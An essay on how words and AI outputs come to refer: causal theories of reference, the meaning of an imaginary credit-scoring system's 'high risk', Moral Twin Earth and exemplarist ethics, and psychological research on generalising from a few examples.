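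### Recent work on the causal theory

In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* (2026), Hao defends a hybrid theory of reference for things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Descriptions of such things often turn out to be false, so Hao proposes that the description include details of the experiment in which scientists fixed the reference. In 1774, for example, Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas he called "dephlogisticated air". His theory of the gas was wrong, but chemists can still use his method to isolate oxygen, so Hao concludes that he was referring to oxygen.

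*Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* (Schloeder, 2025) poses a more radical challenge to both pure and hybrid theories. Both imply that once a naming has succeeded, there is a correct answer about whether any new thing belongs to the kind. Schloeder's counterexample is lead. In 1913, Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table contained over forty substances. Those that shared a place differed in weight, but chemists could not separate them chemically. One of these substances, Radium G, behaved just like lead, but its atomic weight was 206.0, compared with 207.1 for ordinary lead. Soddy was prepared to call it lead, while his colleague Alexander Russell thought it was a different element.

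Chemists used both ways of speaking for about a decade and then settled on Soddy's, apparently because it was more convenient. Schloeder found no sign that they debated what "lead" really meant. On this view, neither the old samples nor the old use of the word had decided the question. A supporter of the causal theory could reply that there was a correct answer but chemists had more pressing concerns. Schloeder responds that scientists care about facts, so they would have looked for the answer if there was one. That isn't conclusive, since people can overlook facts, but it would have been hard to say what evidence could settle the matter. Similarly, people didn't need the word "mother" to distinguish the woman who provides the egg from the woman who carries the child until doctors made it possible for them to be different women.

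### What an AI system's "high risk" refers to

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply the causal theory to SmartCredit, an imaginary AI system that classes a bank customer named Lucie as high risk, so she doesn't get a mortgage. Looking through the roughly 150,000 connections in its network doesn't reveal why the output is about credit risk rather than, say, taste in films. Cappelen and Dever argue that the meaning of an AI system's output depends on the system's history and surroundings, just as a dollar bill's value depends on how people use it and can't be discovered with a microscope.

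SmartCredit has never pointed at anything or intended to name it, so Cappelen and Dever look for something that could replace an act of naming. They suggest its training, in which a scoring rule compared its outputs with the labels people had given to old cases, marking them as high or low risk. On their proposal, this training ties the output to the property of being high risk.

The qua problem arises again when some examples are mislabelled. Suppose a programmer called Pat labels thousands of cases and wrongly marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The cases with that label share the property of being high risk or being A, B or C, but Pat intended to mark only the property of being high risk. The intended property is the natural choice, but choosing it means relying on Pat's intentions, much as hybrid theories rely on the speaker's description.

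What a concept refers to can also depend on which scoring rule a theory of reference uses to match outputs to properties. Suppose that a borrower is high risk and the system lowers its estimate of this from 1% to 0.1%. The penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score, from 1.960 to 1.996, but by 50% under log loss, from 2 to 3, so log loss does more to discourage confident mistakes. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit is especially bad at judging bitcoin speculators. Depending on the rule, "high risk" might then refer to being high risk, or to "being a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk person who isn't one".

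Among such readings, Cappelen and Dever prefer the one that gives the system's users the most knowledge. If there are many bitcoin speculators, the odd reading may give them more, because it makes more of the system's verdicts true. If there are few, the bank may learn more on the plain reading. This is a sensible way to interpret a machine, but it makes reference depend on the users' situation and interests as well as on the causal link to the training examples.

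A separate question is whether chatbots can borrow words that people have already connected to things. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing, as Kripke described it, requires an intention to defer to other speakers, so a system without such intentions would not inherit the reference of the words it produces. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses a proposal by Coelho Mollo and Millière that replaces the intention with two conditions. The system's internal states must carry information about the world through causal relations, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying it.

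Training could count as a history of selection, but it would not solve the strawberry problem. As long as redness and ripeness go together, an internal state that carries information about one also carries information about the other, and training selects that state equally for both.

### What the output means and what the system does

Whichever reading of "high risk" is correct, SmartCredit gives Lucie the same verdict. The reading only affects whether that verdict counts as a mistake.

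The Twin Earth thought experiment also shows that what a robot's concept refers to can differ from what the robot acts on. Suppose a robot learns to fetch water on Earth, and its owner then takes it to Twin Earth, where a different liquid looks like water. If its sensors can't distinguish the two liquids, it will fill the glass with the wrong one. According to the causal theory, its concept still refers to H2O, so its owner can rightly say that it made an error, but that reference doesn't help the robot avoid the error.

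Cappelen and Dever describe the same gap in a stop-sign detector trained on labelled photographs. The network responds to some complicated property of the image, which they call S. Training ensures only that most of the photographs labelled as stop signs have S and most of the others do not. New photographs of stop signs may lack S, and new photographs of other things may have it. A few bits of coloured tape, which a human driver would ignore, can make such a system misclassify an object. Even if the detector's output means "stop sign", a car that relies on it may still drive through the junction without stopping.

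People also misclassify things that their words refer to. Reinikainen gives the example of someone who has seen only very hairy cats and hesitates to call a hairless one a cat, though it is one. He adds that language would be of little use if people had no reliable way to recognise what they were talking about. But people can often correct themselves. Someone who learned the word "gold" from coins and rings will usually stop calling a nugget gold when a chemist says it is fool's gold. An AI system will do this only if its design or training has led it to revise its classifications when it gets evidence about what the samples have in common.

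Revising a concept is risky too. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until its output contradicts many of its original labels. It may have become better than its trainers at detecting cancer. It may have found a medically more useful category than "cancer". Or it may have drifted to a meaningless pattern in blood chemistry. Cappelen and Dever suspect that whether its output is still about cancer may depend on how people decide to talk about such systems in future. A hospital can't wait for that decision, and would have to follow up the patients to find out which of the three has happened.

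## Can "good" be defined by pointing to good people and good acts?

Good people may share an underlying nature, as cats do, or they may share none, like clean tables. If they do share one, someone could point to a few of them, say "good people are people like that", and leave later investigators to find out what goodness is. The moral philosophers Linda Zagzebski and Richard Boyd built theories of this kind on Kripke's and Putnam's account of words like "gold" and "water".

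### Good people are people like that

In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) starts from exemplars, the most admirable people, and gives Francis of Assisi, Confucius and Jesus as examples. People pick out exemplars by admiring them rather than by checking them against a description. As with gold, they can therefore talk about good people without knowing what makes them good, or even with false beliefs about it. Only some members of the community need to be able to recognise an exemplar.

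Zagzebski then uses exemplars to define other moral concepts:

- A virtue is a trait that we admire in an exemplar.
- A right act is what an exemplar would think the balance of reasons favours most in the circumstances.
- A duty is an act that an exemplar would feel guilty for not doing.
- A good state of affairs is one that exemplars aim at.
- A good life is one that exemplars desire.

She begins with people because she thinks a few exemplary acts would not help much in building a complete moral theory. Pointing to the return of a lost wallet doesn't settle whether to keep a friend's secret, for example, but someone who points to a good person can ask what that person would do about the secret.

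In Zagzebski's theory, the study of exemplars is the equivalent of chemistry. She includes in it both psychological research and stories, which she regards as detailed observations of people. Francis of Assisi was poor, religious and fond of animals, and her theory leaves open which of these traits, if any, made him good.

### Good as a cluster of human goods

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, explains what a word refers to by how people use it over time, not by an initial act of pointing. Roughly, a word refers to a property if causal links between the two tend to make what people say with the word increasingly true of that property. For example, people may be able to recognise easy cases, pass on beliefs that are nearly right, and defer to experts. Boyd then says the property regulates the use of the word. Speakers can be badly wrong and still refer to the property. Newtonian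 physicists were talking about mass and energy even though they were mistaken about space and time.

The property could be a cluster of properties rather than a single hidden essence like gold's atomic number. Boyd thinks many important kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together, because some of them make the others more likely or because some mechanism maintains them all. In the case of health, one of his examples, a healthy person usually has most of the properties in the cluster, and medical research can show which ones belong in it. In some borderline cases, there is no correct answer about which of two people is healthier.

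Boyd suggests that "good" names a cluster of this kind. Its members satisfy important human needs and probably include friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation these goods support each other, and arrangements such as democracy, education and ordinary courtesy help hold them together. An act, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or such arrangements.

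On this view, human needs have regulated the use of "good" all along, because people can recognise many of their own needs and those of others. Boyd considers the objection that sixteenth-century talk of the divine right of kings served the kings' own needs. He replies that such talk could help kings only because people already connected moral language with real needs in other contexts; otherwise, an appeal to a "right" would have persuaded nobody.

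Boyd presents this account as plausible but unproven. It depends on the optimistic empirical claim that friendship, freedom and the other goods don't usually undermine each other. If they did, there would be no cluster for "good" to name.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's Twin Earth to argue against theories like Boyd's. They imagined a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" much as people on Earth do. The people there judge acts and institutions with these words, usually try to do what they call "right", and give it special weight in their decisions. But they apply the words to different things.

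Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, fills in the details. Suppose that people on Earth call an option "good" if it produces the most happiness overall, and resent anyone who chooses an option that produces less. People on Moral Twin Earth call an option "good" if they could will it as a universal law, and resent anyone who chooses an option that fails this test. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling then discuss killing one innocent person to save many. The Earthling calls it "good" and the Twin Earthling calls it "not good". The argument runs as follows:

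1. According to Boyd's theory, "good" refers on each planet to the property that regulates its use there.
2. Producing the most happiness regulates the word on Earth, and passing the universal-law test regulates it on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So the word refers to different properties on the two planets, and both speakers may be telling the truth.
4. But the two speakers seem to disagree about whether the killing is good.
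5. So Boyd's theory is wrong about "good".

Once travellers to Putnam's Twin Earth learn that the liquid there isn't H2O, they can accept that "water" means something else there, and they have nothing left to argue about. But if the two speakers on Moral Twin Earth learned which property regulated each planet's use of "good", they would presumably go on arguing about the killing. "Good" seems to be the same word on both planets because people on both use it to decide what to do and whom to blame. If two communities can share the word while different properties regulate it, then causal contact with samples does not fix its reference.

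Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, think that something similar probably happens among humans. They quote Putnam's account of a disagreement with his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought that all government spending on welfare was morally wrong. According to Putnam, Nozick objected even to public schools and thought that if poor children grew up illiterate, that was a problem for private charity. Putnam thought that Nozick gave too little argument for such absolute property rights. Horgan and Timmons doubt that further reflection would have led the two to agree. If different properties regulated each man's use of "wrong", the causal theory implies that they were not contradicting each other, which is hard to believe.

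### Is the intuition reliable?

Dowell (2014) argues in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* that the sense of disagreement in these cases is not evidence about what moral words mean. In Putnam's case, English speakers decide whether their own word "water" applies to a liquid described to them. They are competent with that word, so their answer may show something about its meaning. In the moral case, they judge whether a word in an imaginary foreign language means the same as one of theirs. Someone can be competent with the English word "elm" without being able to say which features of a foreign word would make it a translation of "elm".

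Dowell supports this with evidence about how children learn words. The average child has learned about 60,000 words by the end of high school, or roughly ten a day, many of them from a single encounter. Children also learn moral words early, and it is implausible that they need a field linguist's skills to use "wrong" properly.

This is a good reason to give less weight to intuitions about translation, but some versions of the problem don't involve a foreign language. Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, asks readers to imagine being a patient in hospital after a spaceship crash. Investigators find that the ship came from a planet where total happiness regulates moral concepts, so a nurse concludes that the crash has damaged the patient's moral judgement. The patient still thinks it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to his death to save several others, as in the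 trolley problem. It seems odd that evidence about where a spaceship came from could settle whether this is wrong. The patient isn't translating anything, so Dowell's objection doesn't obviously apply. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* also moves the problem from disagreements between people to the concepts of one person.

Väyrynen accepts the intuition for the sake of argument but denies that it conflicts with Boyd's theory. On that theory, a property regulates a word only if speakers tend to learn more about the property over time. If the two planets' moral views would converge after enough good reasoning, one property probably regulated both words from the start, and the speakers were disagreeing about it. If their views would never converge, even without bias or bad luck, the planets must differ in the role of the word, the accuracy of their initial beliefs, or the reliability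 of their methods. Väyrynen thinks it is then unclear whether they are talking about the same thing.

He also points out an important difference from "water". People on Earth have had no contact with the liquid on Twin Earth, but both moral communities have encountered plenty of acts that produce the most happiness and also pass the universal-law test, which makes it more likely that they are talking about the same thing. His treatment of lasting disagreement is less convincing, because people often think that someone with terrible methods of moral reasoning is wrong about what is good, not that the person is talking about something else.

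### Could goodness attract the word?

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson reply to Moral Twin Earth by appealing to reference magnetism, the idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others. This idea draws on David Lewis's view that some properties mark real similarities between things while others group things arbitrarily. On this account, a word's reference depends both on how people use the word and on how easy each property is to refer to.

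Suppose producing the most happiness fits 95% of Earth's judgements about what is "good" and 80% of Moral Twin Earth's, while passing the universal-law test fits 80% of Earth's and 95% of Moral Twin Earth's. If only use mattered, "good" would refer to different properties on the two planets. But if one of the properties is magnetic enough to make up for a 15-point difference in fit, "good" refers to that property on both. Speakers from the two planets then really disagree, and one planet is wrong in a fifth of its judgements.

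Magnetism can't be equally strong for every word. If a community also applied "red" to some shades of purple, most people would say that its word covered more shades, not that it was wrong about which things were red. So a defender of this reply has to explain why goodness attracts reference so much more strongly than redness does. Inferring this from the apparent disagreement between people on the two planets would assume what the theory is supposed to explain.

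*Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams, 2018) offers a different explanation of why "wrong" keeps its reference when people's judgements vary. It relies on radical interpretation, the view that the correct interpretation of people's thoughts is the one that makes them most reasonable. If people avoid acts they call "wrong" and blame others for them, they are most reasonable if the word refers to wrongness, since wrong acts are the ones that deserve this treatment. This fits the intuition that the word's role matters more than its samples. But the explanation needs assumptions about what deserves blame, so an interpreter would have to know some moral truths before working out what the word refers to.

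### Choosing the exemplars

Zagzebski's theory faces a similar problem when communities admire different people. Suppose one city admires a general who sacrificed a few hostages to save thousands of people, while another admires a general who refused to. If each city defines good people as "people like that", and nothing else determines what "good" means, the cities are not disagreeing about who is good, because they mean different things by the word.

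Zagzebski avoids this result by allowing that a community could be so wrong about its exemplars that even its concept of the good is mistaken. She doesn't think this could happen with "water", because there is nothing to get right when someone points to a liquid and names it. The concession is sensible, but it weakens the comparison with water. If a whole community can point to the wrong people, something other than those people must determine what "good" is about. The obvious candidate is deserving admiration, which is already a moral description, so the theory starts to look like a hybrid of pointing and describing.

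People do admire the wrong people, including charming frauds and successful conquerors. Zagzebski trusts admiration only when it survives reflection and criticism by others, and notes that people have no better guarantee for their sight or memory. But people can check what they see by touching or measuring it. A community whose members all learned whom to admire from the same stories may have no such independent check. Birondo (2017), reviewing Zagzebski's 2017 book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, notes that contempt, the opposite of admiration, is also central to the theory. Contempt could supply examples of people who are not good, but it can be mistaken in the same ways. A better check, suggested by Boyd's theory, is to find out whether the people a community admires help others to meet their needs. But this check relies on a description of what is good.

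Even if all the exemplars are good, they may be good in different ways. Zagzebski cites research by Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig that suggests three types of exemplar: just, brave and caring. "People like that" could then mean people with all three traits, people with at least one, or people with something that underlies all three. A brave but uncaring soldier is a good person on the second reading but not on the first. *Are moral philosophers forming their theories back to front*, a Prospect article on exemplarism for general readers, acknowledges that individual exemplars differ and that their psychology is far more complex than the structure of water.

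More research on exemplars would not necessarily settle which reading is right. If psychologists found that nearly all exemplars were stubborn, they would still have to decide whether stubbornness was part of being good. Chemists can choose atomic number because it explains so much about gold, but what explains most about Francis may be his upbringing, which isn't what made him good. Zagzebski accepts that observation alone doesn't determine which properties count as deep. Sayre-McCord similarly argues in *Good on Twin Earth* that speakers defer to science about "water" but to moral theory about moral words, since science identifies the kinds that explain things and moral theory identifies the kinds that matter morally.

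Zagzebski's definition of a right act is also limited because an exemplar may have different reasons for acting than other people do. For example, an exemplar might have good reason to accept an invitation to a wine tasting that a recovering alcoholic has good reason to refuse. Zagzebski recognises this kind of difficulty and says her theory is not primarily a manual for making decisions.

### What value would have to be like

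A few examples can pick out goodness only if most of them are good, so people would need some ability to recognise value before they knew what it was. Boyd has a reasonable explanation of how they could have this ability, at least for basic needs, since it would be surprising if evolution had left people unable to recognise hunger or loneliness. It is less clear that they can reliably recognise justice in unfamiliar institutions.

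The good cases would also have to belong together. If justice, courage and kindness support each other or have a common source, someone who has seen a few examples could investigate what unites them. If they are separate things that people happen to call good, the examples don't show what to do when justice requires something unkind. Boyd allows that some moral questions may have no answer, and Väyrynen mentions Boyd's later suggestion that "good" might refer partly to each of two versions of the good. That would accurately describe a divided subject, but it would leave people without guidance where the versions conflict.

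Finally, for examples to define "good", one property would have to be a better candidate for its meaning than any other property that fits the same cases. Feeding a hungry child will usually both increase happiness and pass the universal-law test, so adding more examples like it would leave both properties as candidates. Something about value itself would have to favour one of them, such as greater magnetism or being the only one that deserves the role people give to "good". Philosophers have not agreed on whether any property has this advantage or, if one does, which it is.

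Even if we know what "good" refers to, that might not settle what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth, supposing that what the locals call "good" differs from what is good. The visitor can classify every act correctly in both senses, but still has to decide which sense to act on.

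## How do people generalise from a few examples?

Philosophers disagree about what fixes the reference of "cat", but two-year-olds learn to use the word after meeting a few cats. Psychologists have tried to explain how. In their older theories, people compare each new thing with the examples they remember. In a more recent theory, people also consider why someone would show them those particular examples.

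### Typical members

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They rate a robin as a very good example of a bird and a penguin as a poor one, and they largely agree on these ratings. *5.2 Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports that people also classify typical members faster, learn them earlier, and learn a category more easily from typical examples. Some members are doubtful, such as rugs, which someone may count as furniture one day and not the next.

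In 1975, Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of twenty members of each of six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles. Few attributes, if any, belonged to all twenty members of a category, so the lists didn't provide a definition. But the members that people rated as most typical shared the most attributes with the others.

These findings led to prototype theory. A prototype is a summary of a category's typical features, and according to the theory, people count something as a member if it is similar enough to the prototype. This would explain how people can learn a category from a few examples. A child who has seen three robins and a sparrow can average them into something small, feathered and winged, and a blackbird will be similar enough to count as a bird. But an average doesn't include how much birds vary, so the child may not recognise an ostrich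 as one.

### What similarity leaves open

Exemplar models avoid this loss by assuming that people remember the examples themselves. In Robert Nosofsky's version, published in 1986, a person compares a new thing with every remembered example. For features that people can easily attend to separately, such as colour and shape, the calculation is as follows:

1. The distance between two things is *d* = *w*₁ × (their difference in feature 1) + *w*₂ × (their difference in feature 2), and so on. The weights *w* add up to 1 and represent how much attention the person pays to each feature.
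2. Similarity falls exponentially with distance: *s* = e^(−*cd*). A larger *c* makes it fall faster.
3. The probability that the person says yes is the new thing's total similarity to the "yes" examples, divided by its total similarity to all the examples.

The trainer with the blocks said yes to red round blocks and no to blocks that were neither red nor round, whatever their size. Suppose the learner ignores size, *c* is 4, and any difference in colour or shape counts as 1. A red cube differs from the "yes" blocks only in shape and from the "no" blocks only in colour. If the learner puts a weight of 0.75 on colour and 0.25 on shape, the cube's similarity is e^−1, or 0.37, to each "yes" block and e^−3, or 0.05, to each "no" block. The learner then has an 88% probability of saying yes to the cube. Swapping the weights reduces that to 12%.

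The trainer's labels can't show which attention weights are right. No matter how the learner divides attention between colour and shape, each labelled block is at distance 0 from its own group and distance 1 from the other, so the learner has a 98% chance of classifying it correctly.

Examples can teach people how much weight to give each feature if the features vary separately. Nosofsky had people classify semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. When only one feature separated the categories, the weights that best fitted people's answers shifted towards it. But when two features always go together, the learner has to supply the weights. Children seem to have some of these weights early on. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones found that two-year-olds extended a new name to objects of the same shape, rather than the same size, colour or texture.

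The weights also differ between people. In *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) asked children to place similar toys close together on a table and different ones far apart. The children arranged 43% of the sets by visible features such as colour, and 15% by the kinds that adults use. One child put a motorcycle next to a car because both were blue. If a teacher tells such a child that a new word applies to "things like this", the child may apply it to things the teacher didn't intend.

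### Looking like one and being one

In 1989, Lance Rips asked people to think of a round object about three inches across, halfway in size between an American quarter (a 25-cent coin) and a small pizza. They tended to judge it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. The government fixes the size of quarters, while a cook can make a pizza any size. If people classified purely by similarity, the two answers should have matched.

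However, Edward Smith and Steven Sloman reported in 1994 that they could reproduce this result only when participants had to think aloud. This suggests that people use such knowledge when they stop to reason and may rely on similarity when they don't.

Frank Keil's experiments with children, also published in 1989, had clearer results. He told them about doctors who dyed a raccoon black, gave it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, so that it looked and smelled like a skunk. Five-year-olds mostly said it was now a skunk, while children of about nine mostly said it was still a raccoon. But when Keil described a coffee pot that someone had turned into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it was a bird feeder.

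The older children's answers count against the claim that a prototype determines which things a concept covers, because the altered raccoon matches the skunk prototype and the children still denied that it was a skunk. People also have prototypes for concepts with exact definitions. In a 1983 study by Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman, people rated 7 as a better example of an odd number than 447, though they knew that both are odd. So a prototype may help someone recognise members of a concept quickly without determining what the members are.

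Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, describe a common assumption that things belong to a category because of some law-like regularity. The older children in Keil's studies seem to assume this about animals, much as the causal theory of reference does, but not about coffee pots. This makes sense if people classify things partly to make predictions about them. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, notes that someone who recognises an apple can infer how it will taste and that it will bruise if dropped. People can predict more about an animal's young from its parents and internal organs than from dye on its coat.

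A defender of prototypes could count parents and organs as features and give them a high weight, which would make the altered raccoon more similar to other raccoons. But Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, reports that critics doubt whether similarity is defined well enough to explain how people categorise. If a theorist can add any feature and choose any weights, similarity will fit all of Keil's results, but the explanation will come from the choice of features and weights.

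### The size principle

Similarity also doesn't say how far to extend a word. Suppose someone points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". Other Dalmatians are very similar to it, poodles less so and cats less still, but the word could stop at any of these points. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, propose that learners give each candidate concept a probability and update it by Bayes' rule:

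probability of a concept, given the examples ∝ prior × likelihood

The prior is how plausible the learner finds the concept before seeing any examples. The likelihood is how probable those examples would be if the word named that concept. If a speaker picks examples at random from a concept, the chance of picking any particular member is 1/size, where size is the number of members. For *n* examples, the likelihood is (1/size)^*n*, or zero if any example falls outside the concept. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

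For instance, suppose the learner knows of 20 Dalmatians, 60 dogs and 300 animals, and thinks that "dogs" is the most natural thing for a short new word to mean. The probabilities change like this:

| Concept | Size | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 20 | 0.1 | 29% | 56% | 79% |
| Dogs | 60 | 0.7 | 67% | 44% | 21% |
| Animals | 300 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

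After one Dalmatian, for example, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.1/20, 0.7/60 and 0.2/300, and dividing each by their total gives the percentages. The learner then finds the probability that a poodle is a fep by adding up the probabilities of the concepts that include poodles, which gives 71% after one Dalmatian and 21% after three.

The second and third Dalmatians change the probabilities without ruling out any concept that the first one left open. Three Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant "dog", because three dogs picked at random from the 60 would all be Dalmatians only about once in 27 times.

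The size principle can also indicate which feature matters. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss an experiment by Sandeep Prasada and colleagues in which people saw an oddly shaped lump of unfamiliar material. They preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. After seeing several lumps with the same odd shape, they preferred "a blicket", as if it named a kind of object. If "blicket" named a material, it would be surprising for every sample to have the same odd shape.

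A learner still needs a prior that favours some concepts over others. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set of things were equally plausible, the size principle would always favour the smallest set that fits, which contains only the examples. The learner would never apply the word to anything new. Their model therefore gives zero prior probability to almost every set. This excludes concepts like "grue", such as "dogs if first observed before next Monday but cats if first observed thereafter".

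### Testing for suspicious coincidences

In Xu and Tenenbaum's first experiment, 22 students saw one or three examples of a new word and then picked out what else they thought it applied to from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, they chose 76% of the pictures that shared only its everyday category, such as other breeds of dog. They chose only 16% of such pictures after three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, but 91% after three more varied examples, such as three different breeds of dog.

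A simple exemplar model that averages a picture's similarity to each example doesn't predict this narrowing, because a poodle is about as similar to three Dalmatians as it is to one. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with the students' choices at 0.89. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the researchers made everyday categories such as "dog" ten times more plausible in advance, a figure they chose to fit the data. They also built the model's list of candidate concepts from the students' ratings of how similar the pictures were. So the close fit is good evidence about how people use examples once they have such a list, but it doesn't explain how they get it.

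Xu and Tenenbaum then tested three- and four-year-olds with toys. The experimenter named either one toy three times or three toys once each, to check that the children weren't just responding to repetition. The children accepted 40% of the toys that matched only at the everyday level in the first case and 6% in the second, so the difference came from the number of objects.

Spencer and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, suspected a simpler explanation. Three Dalmatians side by side make it easy to notice and remember small details they share, which could lead people to reject other dogs without reasoning about probability. When students saw the pictures together, choices at the everyday level, such as other dogs, fell from 48% after one example to 11% after three. But when different students saw the pictures one at a time, for a second each, these choices rose from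 31% to 53%. The figure was 52% after six pictures in a row, although the size principle predicts that six examples will narrow the meaning more than three.

In later experiments, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, asked 411 adults one question each. Those who saw three examples applied the word more narrowly than those who saw one, whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence. These results did not support the conclusion that the effect depends on seeing the pictures together.

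Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, found the likely cause of the disagreement. They ran 12 experiments with 50 people each, varying the details that differed between the earlier studies. They reproduced both the original effect and its reversal, and the order of the questions mattered most. When the questions with one example came first, the narrowing was large (1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations), even if people saw the pictures one at a time. When the questions with three examples came first, the effect disappeared or reversed.

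Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have already seen three green peppers treat the next one as a fourth example, so they apply its name narrowly too. Spencer and colleagues had asked about three examples before asking about one when they showed pictures in sequence. They had also used this order in two control experiments with pictures shown together, and concluded that order was not the problem. But in those experiments the choices fell only from 25% to 17% and from 16% to 11%, so the order does seem to have weakened the effect.

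Timing may still matter. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data and found that people generalised more narrowly from three examples than from one, but also more broadly when they saw the pictures in sequence. The size principle doesn't predict any effect of timing. In Caplan's model, learners build one meaning from the features they notice, without comparing a list of concepts. Seeing several similar examples on screen together strengthens the features that those examples share. This can also produce narrowing, so narrowing alone doesn't show that people calculate anything like the percentages in the table. Xu and Tenenbaum didn't claim that people do, since they aimed to explain what the learner's reasoning achieves, not the mental steps.

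The evidence from children is a bigger problem for the Bayesian account. Jenkins and colleagues repeated the toy experiment with 41 children and asked parents which of the categories their child knew. In simulations, the Bayesian model predicted a stronger effect in children who knew more categories, but only the children who knew fewer categories narrowed their generalisations. Their acceptance at the everyday level fell from 26% after one example to 0% after three. A second experiment, with ribbons on some toys to make them easier to tell apart, gave the same pattern.

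Using children's own similarity judgements reduced the model's average error by nearly two-thirds, but the model still failed for the children who knew more. This may be because these children had learned that narrow categories often have compound names, such as "sheepdog", and so did not expect a short word like "fep" to name a breed.

### Who chose the examples?

The size principle applies only if the examples are chosen from the concept. Suppose a photographer who specialises in Dalmatians takes pictures of three without knowing the word "fep", and a speaker of the language then confirms that all three animals are feps. The photographer would have taken pictures of Dalmatians whatever the word meant, so every concept that includes them has the same likelihood, and the probabilities stay at the priors of 10%, 70% and 20%. The probability that a poodle is a fep is 90%, however many Dalmatians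 the photographer adds.

Xu and Tenenbaum describe a second study that tested this with unfamiliar computer-drawn objects. In one condition, the experimenter named three very similar objects. In the other, the experimenter named one and offered the child a sticker for finding two more, so the child picked similar ones to be safe. Children in both conditions saw much the same three examples, but they applied the word more narrowly when the experimenter had chosen all three than when they had chosen two themselves. Adults did the same.

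Even infants seem to notice how someone picks examples. In a 2010 study by Hyowon Gweon, Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz, an experimenter took three blue balls from a box, squeaked each one, and handed a yellow ball to a 15-month-old. The infants were more likely to try squeaking it if the box held mostly blue balls than if it held mostly yellow ones. Someone who takes three blue balls from a mostly yellow box probably had a reason to avoid the yellow ones.

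The fruit-picking robot would need to make the same distinction. Suppose that one ripe strawberry in ten is white, and the robot sees photographs of 50 ripe strawberries, all red. If the trainer picked them at random from all ripe strawberries, the chance of getting no white ones would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the robot would have good reason to conclude that the trainer wants only red ones. But if the trainer's farm doesn't grow white varieties, their absence isn't evidence of what the trainer wants. The photographs are the same in both cases, so the robot can't tell from them alone which conclusion to draw.

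Good teachers don't pick examples at random. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who chooses examples to help the learner find the right concept and a learner who knows this. In its simplest form, the model has two rules:

- The teacher shows a set of examples with a probability proportional to how strongly it would make the learner believe in the intended concept.
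- The learner believes in a concept in proportion to its prior multiplied by the probability that a teacher who meant it would show those examples.

Each rule refers to the other, so the researchers calculate them in turn until the answers stop changing. With the figures for feps, a learner who assumes the examples are chosen at random would be 99.8% sure of "dogs" after seeing three different breeds, but only 21% sure after three Dalmatians. A teacher who means "dogs" therefore has a strong reason to show different breeds, and a learner who sees three Dalmatians can infer that the teacher probably doesn't mean "dogs".

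In one experiment, teachers marked points on a screen to show learners the position of a hidden rectangle. They often marked opposite corners, which would hardly ever happen if the points were chosen at random. Learners who knew that a teacher had chosen the points tended to guess a rectangle that fitted closely around them. Two points were then almost enough to identify the rectangle, but only because the learners expected the teacher to mark the corners.

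Learners can also read too much into what a teacher leaves out. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions. When an adult demonstrated one of them, the children explored less and found fewer of the others than when the adult seemed to discover it by accident. They apparently assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. If a trainer hasn't thought of white strawberries, a learner like this would wrongly assume that the trainer had left them out on purpose.

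### How much do teacher and learner have to share?

Xu and Tenenbaum's model gives a rough idea of how much people rely on shared expectations. Fifteen animals can form 2^15 = 32,768 different sets, and Jenkins and colleagues point out that the model includes only 12 of them. Going from 32,768 sets to one takes 15 halvings. The learner's expectations account for more than 11 of these, and the examples for fewer than four. Real learners may consider more than 12 sets, but most of the narrowing must still happen before they see any examples if three are to be enough.

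A learner with different expectations may need many more examples. Suppose a learner finds "spotted animals" seven times as plausible as "Dalmatians", and that there are 25 spotted animals, including the 20 Dalmatians. Each Dalmatian multiplies the odds in favour of "Dalmatians" by only 25/20, or 1.25, so the teacher would have to show nine before "Dalmatians" became more probable. If two concepts have the same number of members, no number of examples that fit both will change the learner's initial preference between them.

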